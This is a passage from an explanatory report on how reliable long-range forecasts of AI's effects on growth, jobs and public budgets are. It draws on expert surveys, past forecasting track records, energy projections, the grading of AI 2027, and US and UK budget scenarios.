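| Public | 2030 | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| Economists | 2050 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2050 | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
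| Public | 2050 | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The overall forecasts are close to the 2.4% average growth of 2021 to 2025, but most official and private forecasters expect growth to slow. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9% to 2.1%, and the two that reach the late 2040s put it at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% for 2050 is about a percentage point above the official figures, a gap as large as the one between their overall forecast and their rapid scenario.

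The forecasts for labour force participation are below.

| Group | Year | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2030 | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) |
| AI experts | 2030 | 61.3% (57.9–65.0) | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% (55.0–64.2) |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 62.0% (59.0–65.0) | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.0% (54.0–63.0) |
| Public | 2030 | 62.0% (59.0–65.0) | 62.0% | 61.7% | 60.2% (56.7–63.8) |
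| Economists | 2050 | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| AI experts | 2050 | 59.7% (53.7–65.0) | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% (45.7–61.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 58.2% (52.0–64.0) | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% (46.8–63.0) |
| Public | 2050 | 60.0% (56.9–64.0) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% (53.3–62.5) |

Even in the slow scenario, the economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario it falls to 55.0%, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference to AI. Those 4.2 points equal about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million. The Congressional Budget Office expects hardly any fall, with participation at about 62.2% in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

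Some of the economists' forecasts were much more extreme than the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts for the rapid scenario, the combined forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45%.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable AI. The most common was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. A few thought that rapid progress could reduce GDP, through social unrest or because many people stop working. Among respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some doubted that the US would still exist, or that its GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

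Anchoring may have kept the forecasts low. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to it.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In February 2026 a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2050 were 3.0% overall and 4.0% in the rapid scenario, each half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. The panel's computer scientists expected growth of 5.5% in the rapid scenario, with participation at 50%.

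### One percentage point for 25 years

The economists' overall forecast for 2050 is growth of 2.5% a year, and their rapid forecast is 3.5%. Compounded over 25 years, growth of 2.5% raises output to $1.025^{25}=1.85$ times its starting level. Growth of 3.5% raises it to $1.035^{25}=2.36$ times, which is 27% higher. The economy doubles in 28 years at the lower rate and in 20 at the higher one.

Karger and colleagues get a slightly smaller gap, with GDP in 2050 of \$54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and \$43.7 trillion in the overall forecast, a difference of 25%. Their gap is smaller because growth in the rapid scenario starts at 3.3% and rises only gradually to 3.5%.

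An extra quarter of GDP is about as much as the US economy has added since 2016, but the full-automation models produce far larger increases. If output grew 18% a year, it would be 63 times as large after 25 years.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks people who expect little growth and people who expect a lot disagree about whether anyone will build a given AI system, but would mostly agree on how the economy would respond to it.

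Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's answers, pooled the distributions, and calculated how much of the total variance came from each of four sources. The table shows the shares for the economists.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
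| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from how unsure the typical economist is of their own forecast, rather than from disagreement between economists. Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and the second accounts for at least 98% of it in every column. Economists who imagine the same AI systems still expect different economic results. They also give different odds of rapid progress, but those differences barely affect their growth forecasts.

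Economists' disagreement about the odds of rapid AI progress has little effect on their growth forecasts, partly because they expect rapid progress to add little growth. In their pooled forecasts for 2030, growth is about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. A quarter of the economists gave that scenario a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising the chance from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. If they expected rapid progress to add 16 points, as full automation does in Korinek and Suh's model, the same change would add 2.1 points.

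The method can detect that situation. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. In this example, the scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

Reading the second row as disagreement about economics has two problems. First, respondents may have pictured different things under the same label. Karger and colleagues say that those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. Second, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. The second problem looks minor, since it involves less than 2% of the total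 variance, judging by the economists' median growth forecasts and the spread of their odds.

A larger problem, which affects only the 2050 forecasts, is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next 20 years open. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 and about economics can still give different forecasts for 2050 because one expects AI progress to stall in 2031. The decomposition would count this as disagreement about economic effects, which may be one reason the second row rises from 11.6% to 39.7% for participation. The result for 2030 is therefore reliable, but the one for 2050 could substantially understate disagreement about AI.

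Cunningham's explanation still fits the published studies better, since the very high estimates all assume AI that does everything. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at *most* tasks, but not all. If the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, an economist could consistently expect 3.5% growth in that scenario and much faster growth once AI can do the rest. A survey that described full automation, and AI in 2050 as well as 2030, would better test who is right about the long run.

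### What Monte Carlo simulation measures

A Monte Carlo simulation shows what a modeller's assumptions imply, but it can't show whether they are right, however many runs it has.

Suppose a modeller believes that average growth to 2050 will be about 2.5%, give or take a standard deviation of 1 point, and has a computer draw growth rates from that distribution. With only a few draws, the average will be somewhat off by chance. This is sampling error, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of draws:

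$$\text{sampling error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the draws and $N$ is their number. Suppose the modeller should have centred the distribution on 3.5%.

| Number of runs | Sampling error (points) | Error from the wrong centre (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

Even a million runs, which make the estimate very precise, leave the projection for 2050 more than a fifth too low. More runs don't correct the width of the distribution either. If the standard deviation should have been 2 points instead of 1, every run is drawn from a range half as wide as it should be.

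More draws can't add a missing equation either. Modellers can look for structural errors only by changing the equations or by comparing models that other people built in different ways. The table of ten growth estimates is a crude comparison of this kind, and its range is far wider than the range most single models produce.

### An example with 1.3 billion simulations

*AI Futures* (2024) is a self-published online book that claims to be based on 1.3 billion simulations of the years 2025 to 2050. It has placeholder text where the author and institution names should be, and no stated connection to the AI Futures Project. Its findings have no value as evidence, but its method clearly illustrates two common mistakes.

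The book gives the exact total as 1,331,478,896 calculations. It lists 64 scenarios, 26 years, 10 economic sectors, 5,000 runs and 4 models, which multiply to

$$64\times26\times10\times5{,}000\times4=332{,}800{,}000$$

This is a quarter of the claimed number. Another chapter gives the same total without the sectors, although the remaining factors multiply to only 33 million. The closest match is 64 scenarios × 26 years × 160 parameters × 5,000 runs, or 1,331,200,000. If that is where the total came from, the book counts every parameter in every run as a separate simulation.

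Even a correct total would be little evidence of accuracy. In the book's own test, the results stop changing after about 3,000 runs, so sampling error is not the main problem. The inputs, which people chose, matter much more. The scenarios combine answers to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI arrives. The book assumes how strongly the answers affect one another, using 0.25 for the effect of AGI on job losses. Logistic curves with a preset ceiling for each sector determine adoption.

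The four models have the same links and differ only in the strength of those links, which is multiplied by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. They test one kind of parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty, because if a link is missing or points the wrong way, all four models share the error.

### Knowing in 2050 and knowing about 2050

The second mistake is in *Temporal Evolution*, a chapter of the same book. Its reported uncertainty falls from ±15.2% in 2025 to ±8.4% in 2031, ±2.4% in 2040 and ±1.1% in 2050. If these figures were right, the forecaster would know more about 2050 than about next year.

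The chapter's reason is lock-in. It assumes that choices about infrastructure and institutions become very hard to reverse by about 2035. This could be true, and someone in 2040 might then predict 2050 quite well. But a forecaster in 2025 doesn't know which choices society will lock in.

Suppose that by 2035 the economy settles on long-run growth of either 2% or 4%, with equal chances, and that growth then varies around that rate with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Forecasters in 2036 know which rate it is, so their forecast of growth in 2050 has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Forecasters in 2025 have to allow for both rates, so theirs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+0.2^2}$, or 1.02 points, which is about five times as large. Settling on one rate therefore makes only the later forecast more precise.

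In general, today's uncertainty about 2050 has two parts:

$$\text{variance today}=\text{average variance left later}+\text{variance of what people learn by then}$$

By 2050, the first term on the right will be close to zero because people will be able to look up what happened. A forecaster who leaves out the second term is assuming they already know the next 25 years of news.

The ± figures in the chapter also describe the spread of estimated probabilities, not of outcomes. Someone can be sure, to within a percentage point, that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads without knowing how it will land. The chapter's probabilities for its three main futures hardly change after 2035, and none comes close to 100%, as one would if the forecaster could tell from lock-in which future was coming.

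The economists in the Karger survey were less sure about 2050 than about 2030. The standard deviation of their pooled overall forecasts rises from 1.5 to 2.2 points for growth and from 4.0 to 6.7 points for labour force participation. Uncertainty can reasonably be smaller for a more distant year in special cases, such as when adoption approaches a known ceiling, but forecasts of growth and employment have no such ceiling to rely on.

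## How accurate earlier long-range projections have been

Few people have made probability forecasts 25 years ahead that were later checked. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts for 53 technologies tested a formula against outcomes that were already known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the closest thing to a real test of human judgement over 25 years. He collected forecasts about world politics in 1988 and 1997 and could not score the last of them until 2022.

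### Forecasts about bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible border changes, including secessions.

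Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine people in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

Each answer got a Brier score:

$$(f-x)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast probability, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the average scores with those of two simple rules. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero, and "Base rate" gives every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

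| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
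| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, both groups beat both rules. The nuclear experts did best, having given the countries that went nuclear an average chance of 72% and the others 9%, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of the forecasts about borders.

Scores get worse with time partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, so the gap between the forecasters and the base-rate rule is more informative. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The nuclear experts' error was two-thirds smaller at ten years and half as large at 25. (The published scores have only two decimals, so these fractions are rough.)

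The experts' advantage comes from three events: the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Because the periods overlap and most questions were asked twice, those events together appear ten times in the scores, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The study had few forecasters and a crude measure of expertise, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3% had to write 0, and 65% of all answers were zero. They also chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They accept that a sceptic can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period of history.

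A single disaster could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts got better scores. If someone had used one by 2007, the experts' average score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

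Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years also raised that estimate too little for longer periods, judging by the formula for compounding a constant yearly risk. The actual risk may have varied from year to year, but the nuclear experts, who were the most accurate, also came closest to the formula.

### Why AI is a harder test

Only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years, so predicting no change was fairly accurate. The same prediction would have been badly wrong for AI, since METR's task horizon rose from two seconds to 110 minutes in about six years. Yes-or-no questions also limit the measured error, because no Brier score can be worse than 1, while a forecast of a growing quantity can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

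The definition of a nuclear test was also the same in 2022 as in 1997, whereas METR has already changed its tasks and the Census Bureau has already changed its question about AI.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest the nuclear experts may have done well because the engineering behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a border change. If so, forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are probably more like the border questions, where expertise didn't help.

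### What is wrong with old forecasts

Instead of waiting 25 years to check a long-range forecast, researchers can score forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the old forecasts.

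Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count as a high-IQ machine. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two sources that researchers found gave different figures, and one counted people from age 15.

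Most old forecasts come without probabilities, which makes them hard to score. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did very well if they gave each a 50% chance, and poorly if they gave each 90%. A high hit rate may also just mean that the questions were easy. Tetlock's study compares forecasters with a simple rule, but few others do. Muehlhauser commissioned a study that aimed to cover at least 400 old forecasts, then advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

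He also complains that people argue about long-range forecasting with anecdotes, with supporters listing prescient forecasts and skeptics listing embarrassing ones. The forecasts that people remember are probably a biased sample too, since striking hits are retold for decades more often than dull misses. A fair test needs every forecast that someone made, including the forgotten ones.

### Thirty years of energy projections

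Government agencies that publish a projection every year come close to meeting that requirement. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects American energy production, use and prices decades ahead. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the agency's main projections since 1994 with what happened.

It did well on total energy use, with an average error of 9.2%, and badly on coal use, with an average error of 36%. The next table shows how the standard deviation of the percentage error grew with the forecast horizon.

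| Years after the first projected year | Total energy use | Electricity sales | Coal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 21% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% | 41% |
| 15 | 8% | 12% | 62% |

The errors in the coal projections grew by about four percentage points for each year projected ahead, a pattern consistent with a misjudged trend. The errors for total energy use grew more nearly in proportion to the square root of time, as errors from accumulated shocks do. This comparison is loose because fewer editions are old enough to test at 15 years than at one.

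EIA attributes the good result to how slowly energy use changes. People keep cars, appliances and industrial machines for many years because they are expensive to replace. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the stability of energy use rather than the quality of the model. Even so, the agency overestimated 81% of the time.

Much of the error in EIA's coal projections came from its assumptions. Its main projection assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary tax credits expire on schedule. Congress kept extending the credits for wind and solar power, so EIA underestimated both. It also underestimated electricity from natural gas. Because all sources together must meet projected demand, these underestimates raised the amount expected from coal, and 98% of the projections of coal-fired electricity were too high.

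EIA calls its results projections of what would happen under stated assumptions, so a change in the law doesn't strictly prove them wrong. That distinction didn't help anyone who had used them to plan a coal mine. *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook* (Nystrom, 2025) reports that the agency skipped its 2024 edition to rework the model.

The spread of errors in the table also leaves out any error that all editions share. EIA's solar projections were off by 46% on average and were usually too low. Yet their spread 14 years ahead is only 0.2%, because the few editions old enough to test that far ahead all missed by nearly the same amount. Using that spread as a prediction interval would have given a very narrow range around a badly wrong number.

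The largest errors are for net imports of oil, which were off by nearly 500% on average. Net imports are what the country uses minus what it produces, and EIA tended to overestimate use and underestimate production. Suppose it projects use of 20 and production of 10, and the true figures are 18 and 12.5. Neither projection is more than 20% off, but projected imports of 10 are 82% above the true 5.5. The percentage error also becomes very large as the true figure approaches zero, which happened when the US became a net exporter in late 2019.

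A projection of AI's net effect on jobs has the same structure, because it subtracts the jobs AI displaces from the jobs it creates. Fairly good estimates of both could still give a net figure that is far too large or has the wrong sign.

EIA buys its economic growth projections from an outside company. The standard deviation of the error in average yearly growth fell from 1.1 percentage points for projections one year ahead to 0.8 for projections 15 years ahead. An error of 0.8 points a year still makes the projected economy about 13% too large or too small after 15 years.

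### One year of *AI 2027*

No 25-year forecast about modern AI has reached its end date, but some shorter ones have. The most thoroughly graded is *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025 and describes a path to superintelligence within three years. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, checked its claims about 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

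For each of 15 numerical predictions, they calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. A quantity that takes two years to rise as much as the scenario predicted for one year has a pace of 50%. Overall, they found that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
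| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends a lot on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For METR's task horizon at 80% success, the pace is 104% when measured against a typical path from their 2025 model, but 66% when measured against the path they originally published, which contained an error.

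The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One author said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that most of this shortfall came from revising the estimated starting point. They now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and that by the end of the year it was helping only about as much as they had assumed it was at the start. The low grade therefore reflects an overestimated starting point as well as slow progress.

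The group later repeated the exercise, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at about 70% to 90%. The group graded itself both times. It was open about its mistakes, but it also chose the categories and averages.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between making the scenario plausible and making it detailed enough to be useful. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Most of the individual claims in AI 2027 had no probabilities attached, so nobody can grade them with a Brier score.

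If progress runs at 65% of the projected pace, an event expected in two years arrives after about three. Over 25 years, a quantity projected to double every year would double only about 16 times, so the projection would be more than 400 times too high.

### Misses in both directions

Other forecasts for 2025 also overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, that year. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

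Forecasters in a survey about AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. However, they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that overestimating benchmark scores shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much.

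Experts have also underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that experts had predicted a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The actual score was 33%.

One bad input can spoil a careful model. In a longer forecast from 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra projected spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when AI might match people. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in a retrospective that she came close on the first two but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the retrospective.

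Over five years, annual growth of 30% multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and annual growth of 200% multiplies it by 243, so the estimate was too low by a factor of about 65. Cotra had taken the 30% mainly from a paper about a single image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had named this growth rate as her least certain input. Alexander adds that several smaller errors happened to point in the same direction, so they compounded when the inputs were multiplied.

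Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" did much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it for getting nearly everything right, but lists some misses. In late 2022, the US restricted chip exports to China about two years earlier than he had predicted, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had predicted. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. People still discuss the 2021 post largely because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

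The annual State of AI Report is a less selective record because its authors grade all their predictions for the following year. Of the 69 they made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely they thought each prediction was, a problem Muehlhauser also raised.

### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts of when AI will match people can't be scored yet, but how much forecasters revise them gives some idea of their reliability. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, the median date for AI to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The two surveys asked similar questions, so at least one of each pair of dates must be far off.

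The median forecast for the arrival of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2033 in February 2026, according to *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032. The scorecard also reports that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. That probably overstates the shift, because 2033 is the Metaculus figure and surveys of AI researchers still give later dates.

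The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. They got later during 2025, and the project's list of articles gives the post on the April 2026 revision the subtitle ["We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"]. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because forecasters who expect next year's news to make their date earlier should move it now. A median that gets earlier year after year suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, although a few surprises in a row would produce the same pattern.

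The group's latest dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments restrict AI or companies slow down, a late arrival won't count against the forecast, so the forecast will be hard to test.

### How much a good start proves

If two models give similar values for 2027, a correct projection for that year is only weak evidence for one over the other, even if they disagree completely about 2050. For example, one model might project a score of 60 on some index in 2027 and the other 64, with a standard deviation of 5 points in measurement error. If the measured score is exactly 64, someone who had thought the models equally likely should raise the second model's probability only from 50% to 58%.

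Five independent results like that would raise the chance to 83%. But benchmark scores, revenue and computing power tend to rise together, so five measures of AI progress in one year provide much less evidence. Researchers can check the Karger survey's 2030 forecasts in a few years, but this will also provide little evidence about its 2050 forecasts, because most of the economists expected similar growth in 2030 whatever they thought about 2050.

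Early results are better at ruling a path out, as a single year of actual investment did for GATE's default run.

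## Which decisions these projections can inform

Governments have to make some decisions before anyone knows how AI will affect the economy. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects tax revenue and spending for Congress every year, and each projection needs some figure for AI's contribution to growth, because leaving AI out would assume that the contribution is zero.

### AI in the official US budget projection

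In its February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. It names wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth. According to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), CBO assumes that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in private non-farm businesses over the coming decade. CBO has published no figure for later years.

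Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, so CBO's 0.1 points should make it about 1% larger. CBO's ordinary uncertainty about growth is far larger than that. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, grows by between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. GDP would be 32% larger at the top of that range than at the bottom by the end of the period.

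The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects real growth of 3.0% a year over the budget period, while CBO projects 1.8%. After ten years, the economy would be 12% larger under the White House projection. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that lower immigration holds down CBO's figure. For AI alone to close the gap, its effect would have to be roughly 13 times as large as the one CBO uses.

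### Comparing two policies

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used a small economic model to project federal debt in 2035 with and without an AI productivity surge. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports the results. In the surge, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. According to Fortune (2026), 2.5% is the median forecast for 2025 to 2030 in a survey of economists, which appears to be the one by Karger and colleagues.

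| Case | Federal debt in 2035 (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% |
| AI surge, full employment | 100.3% |
| AI surge, fewer people in the labour force, support of $5,500 a year each | 108% |
| AI surge, fewer people in the labour force, support of $42,000 a year each | 112% |

The lower level of support is about what unemployment benefits pay now, and the higher level is the average retirement benefit. Together, job losses and generous support offset about two-thirds of the surge's improvement to the debt ratio.

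The four-point difference between the two levels of support, which the table doesn't show, is the most reliable number here. Both cases use the same growth rate, so an error in that rate affects them almost equally. If GDP turned out 3% smaller and the debt stayed the same, the two ratios would rise to about 111% and 115%, still four points apart. A legislator can therefore learn roughly what the more generous scheme costs without trusting either debt forecast.

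However, the comparison is valid only if the policy doesn't change the shared assumptions. People may search less for work when benefits are high, or they may use the money to retrain and find better jobs. The difference also grows with the number of people who need support, so with half as many displaced workers it would be about two points.

### Stress-testing a budget

A stress test checks whether a plan would still work under conditions the planners don't expect. The conditions don't need probabilities, but they must be bad in ways that could make the plan fail.

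Dynan and colleagues add four AI scenarios to CBO's 30-year projection, in which debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056. In the mildest, AI adds 0.5 points a year to TFP growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt ends up 39 percentage points lower, at 136% of GDP. In another, the extra income goes entirely to the richest fifth of people, who pay higher tax rates, and debt ends up 49 points lower. A third adds job losses equal to 2% of workers. In the most extreme, growth is 1 point higher, there are 6% fewer workers, and all the extra income goes to capital owners.

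Greater inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. But the Budget Lab's later work found that AI could also shift income in a way that hurts the budget. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the top federal tax rate is 37% on income from work and 21% on corporate profits. Revenue therefore falls if money that firms used to pay as wages becomes profit. A stress test that only measures whether the rich get richer would miss this shift from pay to profits.

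The larger gap in both studies is that they always pair AI with faster growth. Even in the Budget Lab's worst case, debt is six points lower than with no surge. A finance ministry should also test a case in which AI takes jobs but adds little to output, because that sort of case could break a budget. Adding the costs of lost work and generous support to the Budget Lab's baseline would put debt at about 130% of GDP in 2035. That sum is crude, since the support would go to people displaced by a different kind of AI.

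### Finding the assumption that matters most

Modellers can find where better data would help most by changing one input at a time and seeing how far the result moves. The Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* finds that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other input. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives, income support, lower average tax rates, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI could together undo more than half of that improvement.

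Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 points of the 39-point reduction in debt in their mildest scenario to government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security, the US public pension, raises existing pensions in line with prices rather than wages, so pensioners' incomes would fall behind workers'. CBO's projection rules also let the spending that Congress sets each year shrink relative to GDP.

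Congress has usually not let that happen. Apart from Social Security and the big health programmes, most kinds of federal spending have stayed roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If Congress kept all non-interest spending in step with the faster-growing economy, the 39 points would shrink to about nine. For a given growth rate, then, the largest uncertainty is how much Congress will choose to spend, and better data on AI wouldn't reduce it.

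The ranking of inputs is reliable only if the modeller changes each one by a comparably likely amount. A 2-point change in growth will have a larger effect than a 0.1-point change in interest rates in almost any model. In April 2026, CBO tested four unfavourable economic scenarios separately and found that each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion, or at most 1.6% (CBO 2026). Changing inputs separately also misses links between them. CBO expects faster growth to raise interest rates by about the same amount, and if rates didn't rise at all, debt in the mildest scenario would be another 12 points lower after 30 years.

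### The UK's five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science advises ministers and officials, who mostly need to know whether a policy would cope with very different kinds of AI. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) therefore describes five futures without estimating how likely each is. The futures fall into three groups according to how capable AI is by 2030.

| AI in 2030 | Scenario | Economy | Jobs |
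|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Minimal gain | Losses in certain roles and sectors |
| Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open Frontier | Modest gain | Considerable losses |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | Boom | Some losses, many new roles |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Transformation Economy | Large productivity gains, profits mostly go abroad | Widespread losses |
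| Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Substantial growth | Widespread losses |

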